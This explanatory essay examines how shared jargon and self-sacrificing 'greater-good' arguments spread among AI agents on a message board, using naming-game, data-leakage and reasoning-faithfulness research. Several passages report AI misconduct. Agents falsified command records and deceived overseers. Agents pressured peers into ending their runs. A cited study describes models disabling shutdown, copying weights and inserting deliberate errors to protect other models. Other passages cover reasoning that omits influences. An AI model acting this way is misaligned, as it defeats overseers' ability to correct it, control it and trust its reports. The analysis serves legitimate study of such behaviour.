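The fifth game mattered most. Before it, the two names were balanced, and C knew both and happened to say INBOX. If it had said MAILBOX, B and C would have deleted INBOX, and only A would still have used it. Across all the ways the run could continue, a name wins about 83% of the time once three of the four agents know only that name. C's random choice therefore raised INBOX's chances from 50% to about 83%. Someone who saw only the final vocabulary could not tell that MAILBOX had been just as likely to win.

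A group that follows these rules always agrees eventually. From any starting point, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time. Any agent that didn't know the name would learn it the first time, and each would have deleted all other names after the second. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) games, or six in a group of four, and has some probability p above zero. The chance that the group still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

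The proof does not show how long agreement takes, so the researchers ran simulations. In a group of 1,000, agents first invent names, and the number of different names peaks at about 500. The names then spread and overlap for a long time while most games still fail. Finally, one name takes over fairly suddenly. For a group of N agents, the number of games needed grows roughly as N^(3/2), so a group ten times as large needs about 32 times as many games, or about three times as many per agent. The final switch also takes a smaller share of the total time in larger groups, so an observer could watch a large group for most of that time and see little sign of agreement coming.

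These agents have no training data, earn no rewards and cannot reason about one another, so conventions can form without any of the causes that the other explanations rely on. But these conventions form largely because the researchers wrote a rule that makes partners delete their other names after a success. Language models might not behave that way.

People do something similar. In a 2015 experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola, people earned a reward if they and a partner gave the same name to a face. One name took over in groups where anyone could meet anyone, while local names could survive where the network restricted who met whom. The smaller of the two July boards may have kept its local habit of using hyphens instead of underscores for the same reason.

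### Language models play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a version of this game. Each agent reads a prompt about Player 1 and Player 2, who pick letters from a list at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt includes a record of the agent's last five games and asks what Player 1 should pick to maximise its own score. It doesn't mention that the partner changes or that there is a group. The program shuffles the list for each agent and each game so no letter benefits from coming first.

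In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. All four models tested, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed group-wide conventions. Three did so by the fifteenth population round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round is a unit of time that grows with group size, so that groups of different sizes can be compared. Groups of up to 200 agents also formed conventions, in about the same number of population rounds, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

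When agents could choose from the full alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents with no history already preferred it. Here the convention effectively came from the model's training, and interaction only spread it. The choice between Q and M is more interesting because agents with no history showed no significant preference, but the groups still favoured M.

For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced this bias to the third game. Suppose an agent picks M while its partner picks Q, and in the next game picks Q while its partner picks M. After these two failures, it picks M 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, it picks Q only 45% of the time. A model with no bias between the letters would give the same figure in both cases. Over the most likely histories, the share of agents picking M went from 51% in the first game to 49% in the second and 56% in the third. The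 bias then grew because agents met M more often in successful games and so used it more.

So single agents lacked the group's bias only when their memories were empty. One model given the right history does lean towards M, and that lean must be stored in its parameters. Interaction produced the histories in which the lean shows up. Training after pretraining doesn't seem to be necessary for such a bias. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, using two random strings that it initially treated alike, a strong bias appeared by the second game.

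The researchers also tested how many agents it took to overturn a convention. After a group had agreed on one letter, they introduced agents that always picked the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. METR did not measure how suggestible the July agents were, but if they were like the most easily converted groups, a few persistent organisers could have set the board's usage.

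### Did the models already know how the game ends?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models formed conventions spontaneously. Their training data probably includes research on coordination games, so a model might recognise the game, remember how such games turn out and play accordingly. This would be data leakage, where a model appears to produce a new result but could have recalled it. Barrie and Törnberg argue that nobody could tell leakage from spontaneous convention formation by looking only at the agents' moves.

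To find out what models know, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 of them the rules of the game and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They put each question to each model ten times, had GPT-4.1 mark the answers and checked its marks by hand. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting convergence, though many did so correctly. Flint Ashery and colleagues had tried to guard against leakage by replacing the letters with random strings, but Barrie and Törnberg think a model could still recognise the game's structure.

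The best argument in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) is that the models recognised a different game from the one in the experiment. In the answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 predicts that players will "lock in" to their first success. That works for two players who meet repeatedly, but in a group it would prevent the agreement that the recalled advice was supposed to explain. If A and B locked in INBOX while C and D locked in MAILBOX, the four would stay divided forever. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player.

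A model might instead recall a more flexible rule: keep your letter after a success and switch after a failure. Llama 3.1 nearly follows this rule in its second game, keeping a successful letter 99.4% of the time and abandoning a failed one 97.3% of the time. But a group choosing between two letters would never agree either if it followed the rule strictly. When an agent that picks Q meets one that picks M, both switch, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement has to come from how agents respond to longer histories, and no simple advice from the literature covers those.

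The reply also cites the agents that always picked the minority letter. A model that only remembered the standard advice would have stayed with the established letter, but whole groups switched. Even without such agents, some Llama 3.1 groups dropped a letter they had agreed on. These reversals are good evidence that the agents were reacting to what happened in the game.

Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation's code that deletes other names after a match, which they say makes agreement trivial. The simulation's authors reply that the rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that it helps a pair agree without ensuring that different pairs agree with one another. Their follow-up paper on group size offers a better defence. In it, an agent drops only its oldest game when its memory is full and can pick either word at any time, yet groups still nearly always agreed.

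The dispute is not settled. Both sides rely on asking models what game they think they are playing, and a model that can name a game when asked may not use that knowledge while playing. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a completely new game or by strict control over the training data, and they suggest looking inside models for signs that they recognize the game. Neither side has run such a test in these papers. The reply accepts that leakage is a real problem for this kind of research. It suggests that leakage would spoil studies of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, because most of the models tested said they had based their choices on the literature.

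Leakage is a bigger problem for social scientists who want to use models in place of people than it is for explaining the July jargon. Barrie and Törnberg note that a version of it occurs in people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. An agent that adopts a convention because it has read that conventions help is still following a convention. And it could not have learned from its training that other agents on this board were using INBOX.

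### What changes as the group grows

The number of agents can affect which convention wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025, later published in PNAS) simulated groups ranging from two agents to many thousands. Running a language model for every move would have been impractical, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each of two words given every possible memory of up to five past games. Each game has four possible outcomes, depending on which word each player picks, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. The simulation then looked up the probabilities in a table. The researchers checked that its results closely matched games played by the models themselves.

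They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, chosen because models tend to be biased about them. In groups of 24, interaction strengthened a preference for "Mexican" over "American", created one for "African" over "White" in agents that had started out neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay". The words are only labels in this game, so a group that settles on one is not expressing a view about people. The direction also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his", although the individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences.

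Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Llama 3.1's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

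In a small group, a few lucky early matches can carry either word to victory. In a large one, luck averages out and the model's small leanings decide the result. The researchers describe the limit of a very large group with this equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents that leave memory k, and the second adds those that arrive at it. The equation has no randomness, so the starting shares determine all later shares. For most combinations of model and words, it leads to complete agreement, but large Llama groups never settled on a single word when the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

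This makes it harder to separate interaction from training. The convention was a matter of chance in the run with four agents, but a large enough group of agents running the same model would settle on the same word every time. That outcome would be as much a property of the model as its preference for the letter A. If the July board worked like this game, a second run with the same models might well have produced much of the same vocabulary.

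But the board may not have worked like this game, because its agents didn't all start at once or meet in random pairs. Hundreds of newcomers read the same early messages, so an accident in those messages could have influenced all of them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) may be a better guide because it models how an agent's choice of opinion depends on the opinion of the whole group. The researchers fitted one number for the majority's pull and another for the model's own bias, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's pull stayed about the same or increased slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. They conclude that large groups are at least as likely to become misaligned as the groups of 50 in their main experiment. Under those conditions, an early majority could persist even if the model leaned slightly the other way.

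Baronchelli warns against placing groups as different as the July agents and smaller simulated societies on a single curve. He also co-authored the 2006 model, the experiment with people, both language-model papers and the reply to Barrie and Törnberg, so much of the evidence for this view comes from one line of research. Most of that evidence also uses one kind of game.

### Worlds where nobody rewards a shared word

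Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, so a harder test is whether shared terms appear when agents have other things to do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that the company Emergence AI built for agents that run for weeks. The town has more than 40 locations, live news, New York weather and over 120 tools. Agents have roles such as scientist or conflict mediator. They need resources to keep functioning, and they can change the town's rules if 70% of those voting agree.

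The town also lets phrases outlast the conversations they appear in. Each agent has a record of past events and conversations, a diary that it writes and rereads, and notes on its relationships with others. It can also post on public billboards. A phrase from one conversation can therefore reappear days later in another agent's diary or in a proposal for a vote.

In the first season, five of these towns ran for 15 days. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed models from different companies. The roles and starting conditions were the same, but some towns kept a stable government while another lost its whole population. Akkil and colleagues also found that agents behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model towns. So an agent's neighbours affected its behaviour, although this finding is about behaviour in general and not vocabulary.

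The second season, published in September 2026, followed eight towns of ten agents. According to Baronchelli, agents in one town came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents in another town said "the ledger remembers" to warn that someone's past conduct could be held against them. Such phrases started with a single agent and spread to others, who soon stopped explaining them. Some became patterns for making new phrases. No one instructed the agents to do any of this or rewarded them for it.

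This is better evidence than the naming game that conventions can appear as a by-product of other activity. But each town ran only once, so nobody knows whether "cold hands" would appear again in a second run or something else would take its place. In the naming game, groups of about this size often ended up with different words in different runs.

The expressions were not entirely new either. Engineers already call a check by people outside a project a "cold eyes" review, which is very close to "cold hands". The ledger has a parallel in *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin about a different simulated world, where an agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Agents on two unrelated platforms described records as having a memory. They probably learned that image from human text, where it is common, and applied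 it to the records in their own worlds.

TerraLingua begins with much less than Emergence World. Its agents live on a grid, look for food, reproduce and die. They can also write texts, called artifacts, which other agents can edit and which remain after the writer dies. A separate AI system studies the logs without intervening. The researchers report cooperative norms, attempts at government and families of texts in which later agents built on earlier ones. Because the texts persist, a convention can reach agents that never met the one that started it.

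In a later run, the researchers planted a text to see what the agents would do with it. Cognizant (2026) describes it as a satirical scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models, and reports that it became an ethical framework for the agents. This case is useful because we know that people wrote the text as a joke and did not assign it the serious role the agents gave it.

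### Jargon that works and jargon that only spreads

Baronchelli gives several reasons why messages in Emergence World became hard to read. Some were compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical words that didn't clearly refer to anything. It is a mistake to treat all of these as a private language, because an expression is a working convention only if agents use it in roughly the same sense and respond to it as its users expect.

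| Type of message | Example | Is it a working convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | `CAN_SHARE_STATE_FILE_VIA_BOARD_CHUNKS`, from the July board | Not necessarily, because a reader with the same background can fill in the missing words without any prior agreement |
| Shared metaphor | "Cold hands" for independent reviewers | Probably, if agents consistently use it this way and send such reviewers when asked |
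| Technical words with no clear referent | "Mouthless action-change" | There is no evidence of it, because repeating a phrase does not require understanding it |

*En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, a report on the second season in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, lists several phrases that the researchers could not decode, including "True Kintsugi", after the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery with gold. The agents may have understood these phrases, or they may have been copying an impressive-sounding style from one another, in which case the phrases spread without conveying anything.

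The researchers understood several of the terms La Nación lists, although its headline claims that agents invented the language to keep humans out. In the town that ran on GPT-5.5, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean that someone had checked for a signal and found none, which they treated as evidence. In the town that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. Agents in the mixed town used "cold read" 1,472 times for an independent check that would settle a dispute. La Nación doesn't report how those uses were divided among the models, but if agents on several models used the term, a group doesn't need to share a model to share a term.

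High counts can be misleading, though. La Nación reports that agents used the ledger phrase almost 5,000 times in 16 days. If they were all in one town of ten, each agent used it an average of about 31 times a day. At that rate, it may have become a stock phrase used out of habit that no longer conveyed much of the original warning.

HOLD and VETO on the July board are stronger examples than any of these because their meaning affected what agents did. METR's transcripts show agents waiting or complying, and complaining when someone else did not. BIND_FORGE, which METR could not explain, may have worked just as well for the agents involved, or meant nothing to most of them.

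Interaction can explain how requests to sacrifice a run became a normal part of the board and why they all used the same word, but not why an agent would agree to one. An agent gives up almost nothing by matching another agent's word, and both benefit, which is why the naming game gives both players the same score. An agent that followed a request to sacrifice its run expected to lose something, and the benefit went to others.

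## Whether greater-good talk guides what agents do

In the cases METR quotes, agents that agreed to give up a run usually wrote down a reason first, as EARLY[big] did before it concluded "Sacrifice rational." The written reason may explain the agent's choice, but an agent can also write a good argument for something it would have done anyway.

### Three readings of "Sacrifice rational"

On the guidance reading, EARLY[big] acted because of its argument that the others' gain outweighed its own loss, and it would have refused if the loss had been greater.

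On the justification reading, EARLY[big] was already likely to go ahead, perhaps because other agents had told it to or because training had made it quick to cooperate. The argument accompanied the decision but had little effect on it.

The script explanation is that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story. Human writing has many scenes in which a doomed member of a team hears a plea, hesitates and agrees. A model that has learned such scenes could produce both the plea and the agreement.

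The three readings predict different things when the stakes change.

| What changes | Guidance | Justification | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a good chance of passing its own task | It usually refuses | It still agrees, and plays down its chances or finds another reason | It agrees as often as before, or more often |
| The result would help 2 agents instead of 500 | It refuses more often | It still agrees, and mentions the number less | It agrees with much the same speech |
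| The request says "end your run early" instead of "sacrifice" | No change | No change if the pressure is the same | It agrees less often, in plainer words |

The "more often" under the script reading is there because stories of sacrifice tend to be about people with a lot to lose.

Agent 49903 had the best prospects of the agents whose deliberations METR quotes at length, and it withdrew from its experiment, as the guidance reading predicts. However, it doubled its estimate of the risk just as it was deciding to withdraw, and EARLY[big] lowered its estimate of its own chances just before it agreed. Both changes favoured the choice the agent was about to make. This could be honest deliberation, since people also revise their estimates while thinking, but it's what the justification reading predicts.

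KAM1196A is another case that doesn't fit the guidance reading well. It first agreed out of deference to the group, and later, under pressure, reached the same conclusion by weighing the expected total and its promise. Since its conclusion stayed the same when its reason changed, neither reason is likely to be the whole cause.

### What planted hints reveal about written reasons

Researchers can check whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence that they put there themselves. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, they ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The usual measure of faithfulness is then

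faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those, faithfulness is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of what the model writes is false.

Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025 on reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), faithfulness was as low as 25% for some types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher figures for a later set of models, 69.7% or 82.6% overall, depending on which of two automatic classifiers judged the reasoning. Models in every family acknowledged hints that worked by social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

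This is a problem for anyone reading the July transcripts, where the most likely hidden influence is pressure from other agents. In the passage METR quotes, EARLY[big] wrote about its own utility and did not mention that several agents had just told it to go ahead. But other agents did mention the pressure, in phrases such as "Team asks test" and "peers doing it". The hint studies mostly find that models leave influences out, so they give less reason to doubt an influence that a model does report, particularly an unflattering one.

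The reasoning is still a better place to look than the messages. *Lie to Me* found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its reasoning and 5.3% of its answers. The paper treats these keyword counts as a rough guide. If the July agents had a similar gap, their messages to one another would omit a lot that was in their private reasoning.

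Counts of agents' motives can also depend on which classifier is used. The two classifiers in *Lie to Me* differed by about 13 points overall and by 43 points on hints that invite sycophancy, which is agreement with someone else's stated opinion. METR used a similar automatic method to find that 21 of 100 agents mentioned helping peers, and a second classifier might have produced quite a different number.

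A model may also settle on an answer before it finishes reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 result, "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that some fixed their answers early and kept writing as though still deciding. Such early commitment is close to the justification reading and is most plausible for simple choices, such as whether to agree to a request. An agent planning a long technical experiment has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so more of that reasoning probably affects what the agent decides.

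*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* counters that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider different facts, which might then produce the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but its steps would still have caused the answer. EARLY[big] could fit this description. Pressure from other agents may have led it to write that its prospects were near zero, and that sentence may then have led it to agree. In that case, the guidance and justification readings would each be partly right.

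The agents don't seem to have written their reasoning to impress a scorer. METR noticed that they worked hard to falsify the record of their commands but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen those too. One agent did consider this, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." METR isn't sure why the agents were unconcerned, and suggests that they may have learned from training that scorers ignore their reasoning. This makes deliberate posturing less likely, though an agent can rationalise a choice even when it doesn't expect anyone to read its reasoning.

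### The agent that asks and the agent that agrees

A recruiter can use a moral argument without believing it. METR quotes the message in which ARVO36861B pressed KAM1196A to keep its promise, but not the reasoning behind it. One of the agents that PHASEONE[big] had told to find volunteers appears in METR's account as 36861. If that is the same agent, ARVO36861B may have been using moral pressure to try to complete an assignment.

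A recruiter that cared only about its own task would also have sent such messages. In the break-even calculation, if the experiment goes ahead, the volunteer loses p and every other agent, including the recruiter, gains d. Asking someone else to make a sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of altruism. Agent 49903, for example, proposed the scoring experiments but backed out of its own.

The volunteer's motives may differ from the recruiter's. KAM1196A may have found the argument about hundreds of other agents convincing even if ARVO36861B used it cynically. A recruiter might also sincerely want to help the group but recruit an agent that agrees to whatever a coordinator asks.

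In an experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one agent gives its view on a moral dilemma, reads arguments from three peers and then decides. The researchers' prompts assign the peers their roles, such as a supporter with a particular position on the rating scale. Since the peers argue as they were prompted to, a change in the deciding agent's view is a response to their arguments and isn't evidence of whether they are sincere.

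In another experiment in the same paper, a model is told to begin its reply with a rating from 1 to 7 and then justify it in a sentence or two. Because the justification comes after the rating, it cannot have produced the rating. On the July board, agents usually gave their reasons before they acted, so those reasons could have led to the act.

### Small groups and moral dilemmas

If agents persuade one another with appeals to the greater good, models in a group should accept more harm for a good outcome than models working alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. A utilitarian judgement favours whatever produces the most good overall, even if it means harming someone or breaking a moral rule.

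The researchers used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, a model read a dilemma, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, and rated the act on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Each agent gave a rating in every round and then reflected privately on the discussion. The researchers ran each trial three times.

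They estimated the effect of being in a group with this model, shown here without the terms for differences between dilemmas and repetitions:

log odds(rating above k) = β × group − κₖ

The variable "group" is 1 for a group and 0 for a single model, and κₖ sets how common ratings above level k are for a model alone. Being in a group multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^β. Across all the dilemmas, β was 0.31, which raises the odds by about a third. In personal dilemmas, where the agent harms someone directly, β was 0.59, which raises the odds by about 80%. If a model alone rated an act above 4 in 30% of these cases, a group would do so in about 44%. The odds did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

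| Model | β for groups compared with single models | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

For GPT-4.1 the effect was significant only in groups of three. Otherwise, it made little difference whether an agent had one partner or two.

Human groups show a similar shift. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research finding that people become more utilitarian in groups solely because they pay more attention to consequences. The researchers gave their models the same questionnaire, designed to separate concern for consequences, respect for moral norms and reluctance to act. In their abstract, they conclude that the models shifted for other reasons, either giving less weight to norms or becoming more impartial between people.

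The evidence for this difference is mixed. When the researchers combined the results from all six models, the only significant change on that questionnaire was greater approval of acts that both produced the best outcome and respected the norm, which they say resembles the human pattern. The differences from people appear in the individual models' results. GPT-4.1 groups, for instance, became more willing to break a norm when doing so gave the best outcome.

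A second questionnaire measures impartiality separately from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end, but the paper's text and table disagree about the results. According to the text, groups became more impartial. In the table, five of the six models have lower impartiality scores in groups than alone, and five have higher scores for willingness to harm. If the signs in the table are reversed, the text is right about impartiality, but groups also became less willing to harm people, which conflicts with the main result. The evidence for the shift itself is much stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

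The ratings may have shifted because of the extra text from six rounds of discussion, rather than because other models took part. A single model gave its rating without that discussion. A fairer comparison would let a single model argue with itself for just as long.

The researchers also looked at what the agents wrote. Emotional, abstract or harm-focused arguments did not make the models more utilitarian, although these features matter in people. This counts slightly against the guidance reading, because if the arguments caused the change, one would expect some feature of them to predict it. But the researchers took these measures from studies of people, and models may respond to features that nobody measured.

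The attack on Hugging Face resembles these dilemmas more than the self-risking experiments do. In the dilemmas, an agent decides whether to harm someone for the sake of others, while the volunteers on the board risked their own runs. In the dilemmas, a model also only gives an opinion, such as rating pushing someone as a 5, and doesn't have to act on it.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the group experiment, but research on single models suggests that a prompt's wording can affect how utilitarian a model appears. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a claim that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than the older GPT-4o. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several, GPT-4o often refused to answer because the prompt asked "Should I...?" When Himmelreich asked instead whether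 the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested tended towards utilitarian answers. In the footbridge version, where someone has to push a person to stop the trolley, reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than the others, but they also often refused or gave non-utilitarian answers.

If a small change in wording can have this much effect, an agent's agreement on the board may have depended on how the recruiter phrased the request. The script reading predicts this, but the guidance reading is consistent with it only if the new wording also changed what the agent thought the costs and benefits were.

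### Altruism or a shared goal

Altruism means setting back your own aims to help someone else with theirs. Agents that all want exactly the same thing don't need it. If every agent on the board had wanted as many agents as possible to pass, ending one run to help the rest would have served the aims of them all, including the agent whose run ended.

Agents running the same model can still have different goals. The instruction "Capture your flag" can be worded identically for every agent but refer to a different flag for each. One agent can then succeed while another fails, even if they are otherwise identical.

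The July agents seem to have kept track of this difference. EARLY[big] wrote that its sacrifice "yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". Here "our" must mean EARLY[big] alone, because the sentence contrasts "our chance" with the team. These agents often used "we" for themselves, so their use of it isn't evidence that they saw the board as one large self. In METR's paraphrase, another agent asked whether a peer's success would improve its own score, then decided to help anyway because it had plenty of budget. That fits mild altruism better than a single shared goal.

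Copies of a model could also reach the same result through self-interest. Suppose a group of N + 1 identical agents has to choose a rule before any of them knows who will have to run a risky experiment. Under the rule "agree if asked", each agent has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the volunteer and losing p, and otherwise gains d. Its expected gain is

(N × d − p) ÷ (N + 1)

This is positive when N × d is greater than p, which is also the condition for a sacrifice to raise the total number of passes. So a selfish agent would choose the same rule as one that cares about everyone equally. But once that agent knows it is the volunteer, it does better by refusing. It would go through with the experiment only if it reasoned that its copies would make the same choice, or if it felt bound by the rule. None of the agents METR quotes reasons about copies this way, although KAM1196A did give weight to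 its promise.

A group can also behave as though it had one goal when none of its members has that goal. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, describes a result from researchers in Canada and Germany about simple agents, such as bees, that follow simple rules when they interact. A group of these agents is mathematically equivalent to one larger agent dealing with many environments at once. The bees don't need to know or care about the larger agent.

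Some models protect other models even when the user has given them a different goal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that all of them acted to protect another model without being told to. Their methods included putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling shutdown processes and copying model weights elsewhere. A shared task can't easily explain this, because the models put protecting the other model ahead of the user's goal.

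Fortune (2026) reports two explanations from the researchers. The first, the script reading, is that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting loved ones, or even strangers. The second is that they may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", which would be closer to a real motive. Both explanations predict that a model will sometimes protect another, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which is right. This protection also differs from the help in the July experiments, because the models weren't giving up their own chance of success.

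### "Civilizations", "sacrifice" and other human words

Arguments about whether the agents "sacrificed" anything are often about feelings as well as behaviour. Patel compares the volunteers to soldiers in a trapped platoon who risk being shot so that the others can learn where the enemy is. He acknowledges the objection that these agents had nothing to lose, but replies that it's troubling if an agent that thinks it is doomed helps the other agents instead of alerting a person. He adds that KAM1196A clearly believed it was giving something up.

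The first reply makes a fair point about safety, but it doesn't show there was a sacrifice. The second is partly right, since KAM1196A believed it was giving something up, but it also believed it had less to give up than most.

Olson thinks such language leads readers to a conclusion before they have seen evidence for it. She borrows the critic Steven Poole's word "unspeak" for terms that contain a hidden argument, and says "civilization" makes people imagine motives and a society. She argues that one could describe a virus just as dramatically, because infection also involves complex interactions and coordination. She prefers OpenAI's explanation, which cites reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication.

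Persistence explains much of what the agents did, but persistence alone would lead an agent to keep working on its own task, so it can't explain why one would agree to end its run for others. The virus comparison is also limited, as Olson partly concedes when she notes that viruses don't operate through language. An agent may stop when it reads a veto or continue when it reads GO. This is hard to describe without some word for requests and reasons, and Olson herself writes in her column that the agents "deceived their human overseers".

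The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a more fundamental objection, which Gardels (2026) summarises in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth holds that consciousness is inseparable from life, so complex computation isn't enough to produce it. He was writing about AI in general, before the July attack. If he is right, no agent on the board felt fear or loyalty, whatever it wrote about its gut. But the agents could still have had goals in the sense that matters for predicting their behaviour.

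The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A chess player can predict a computer's next move by treating it as wanting to protect its queen, without supposing that it feels anything. Patel makes a similar defence in an addendum to his post, where he writes that the agents' behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and motivation. Olson quotes him as writing "difficult", which is easier to defend.

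A functional description still has to predict something. An agent that cares about its peers in this sense gives their success some weight, so it should accept a small loss to help them a lot and refuse when the loss gets large enough. If an agent agreed to every request whatever the stakes, "obedient" would be a better description than "caring". Describing an agent as "afraid of death" would predict that it tries to keep running. METR reports that agents seem to have backed up their notes on the board before restarts, but an agent that needs its notes to finish a task would do the same, so fear isn't needed to explain the backups.

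"Death" is also misleading because the model behind EARLY[big] was unchanged when the run ended, and hundreds of other instances could carry on. EARLY[big] lost its run, its context and its chance of passing the task. Giving those up can be called a "sacrifice" if the agent valued them.

"Civilization" conveys that agents passed on what they had learned, which "a set of runs" would not. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages. But the word also suggests laws and lasting institutions, and the board's agents couldn't even enforce a HOLD.

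Ananthaswamy would rather set the wording aside and ask whether the group did something its members were unlikely to manage alone. He points out that termites a few millimetres long build nests six or seven metres high, so a group can do far more than its members could alone, and we don't need to assume they have noble motives. But termites don't send one another arguments, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the arguments on the board made any difference.

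## Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers would have to change one thing at a time and rerun the agents to learn whether the words and arguments on the board made any difference. The table gives each explanation's predictions for four such changes. An asterisk marks a prediction that another explanation in the same row shares, so seeing that outcome would not distinguish between them.

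| What changes | Inherited text | Reinforcement learning | Conventions between agents | Deliberate strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training text has no forum threads or stories of sacrifice | Clipped notes and noble reasons become rare | Both come back if they still go with success* | Groups still settle on shared terms, made from other words* | Agents still fit their wording to the reader, using other words* |
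| The model has had less RL | Little change* | Agents write fuller sentences and help one another less | Groups still settle on shared terms* | Little change* |
| The agent works alone | Same style and same reasons* | Same style and same reasons* | Local terms don't appear* | Wording meant for a reader disappears* |
| The agent has more to lose, or the group more to gain | Same pleas and same answers* | Same pleas and same answers* | Same answers, if agreeing is the custom* | Recruiters fit their pleas to the stakes, and readers weigh them |

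No single change isolates conventions that form within a group, so a researcher could run many groups of the same model and see whether they settle on different words. Habits from training should be the same in every group. The groups would have to be small because large ones may all settle on the same word.

Only the first change has been tested directly. Tice and colleagues retrained small models to test it, but they measured the models' choices, not their vocabulary. Retraining a large model for every suspected source would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to connect an output to its training data.

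### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had been missing. For an output q and a training example z, the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is large when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) measure how the losses on q and z respond to a small change in each parameter. If the gradients point the same way, learning z also made q more likely, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the training data curves in each direction.

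If a model has two parameters, with ∇L(q) = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (3, 0), and the curvature is 1 in both directions, the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. If the curvature in the first direction is 10 instead, the score falls to 0.6, because the rest of the training data strongly constrains that parameter, so removing one example would barely change it.

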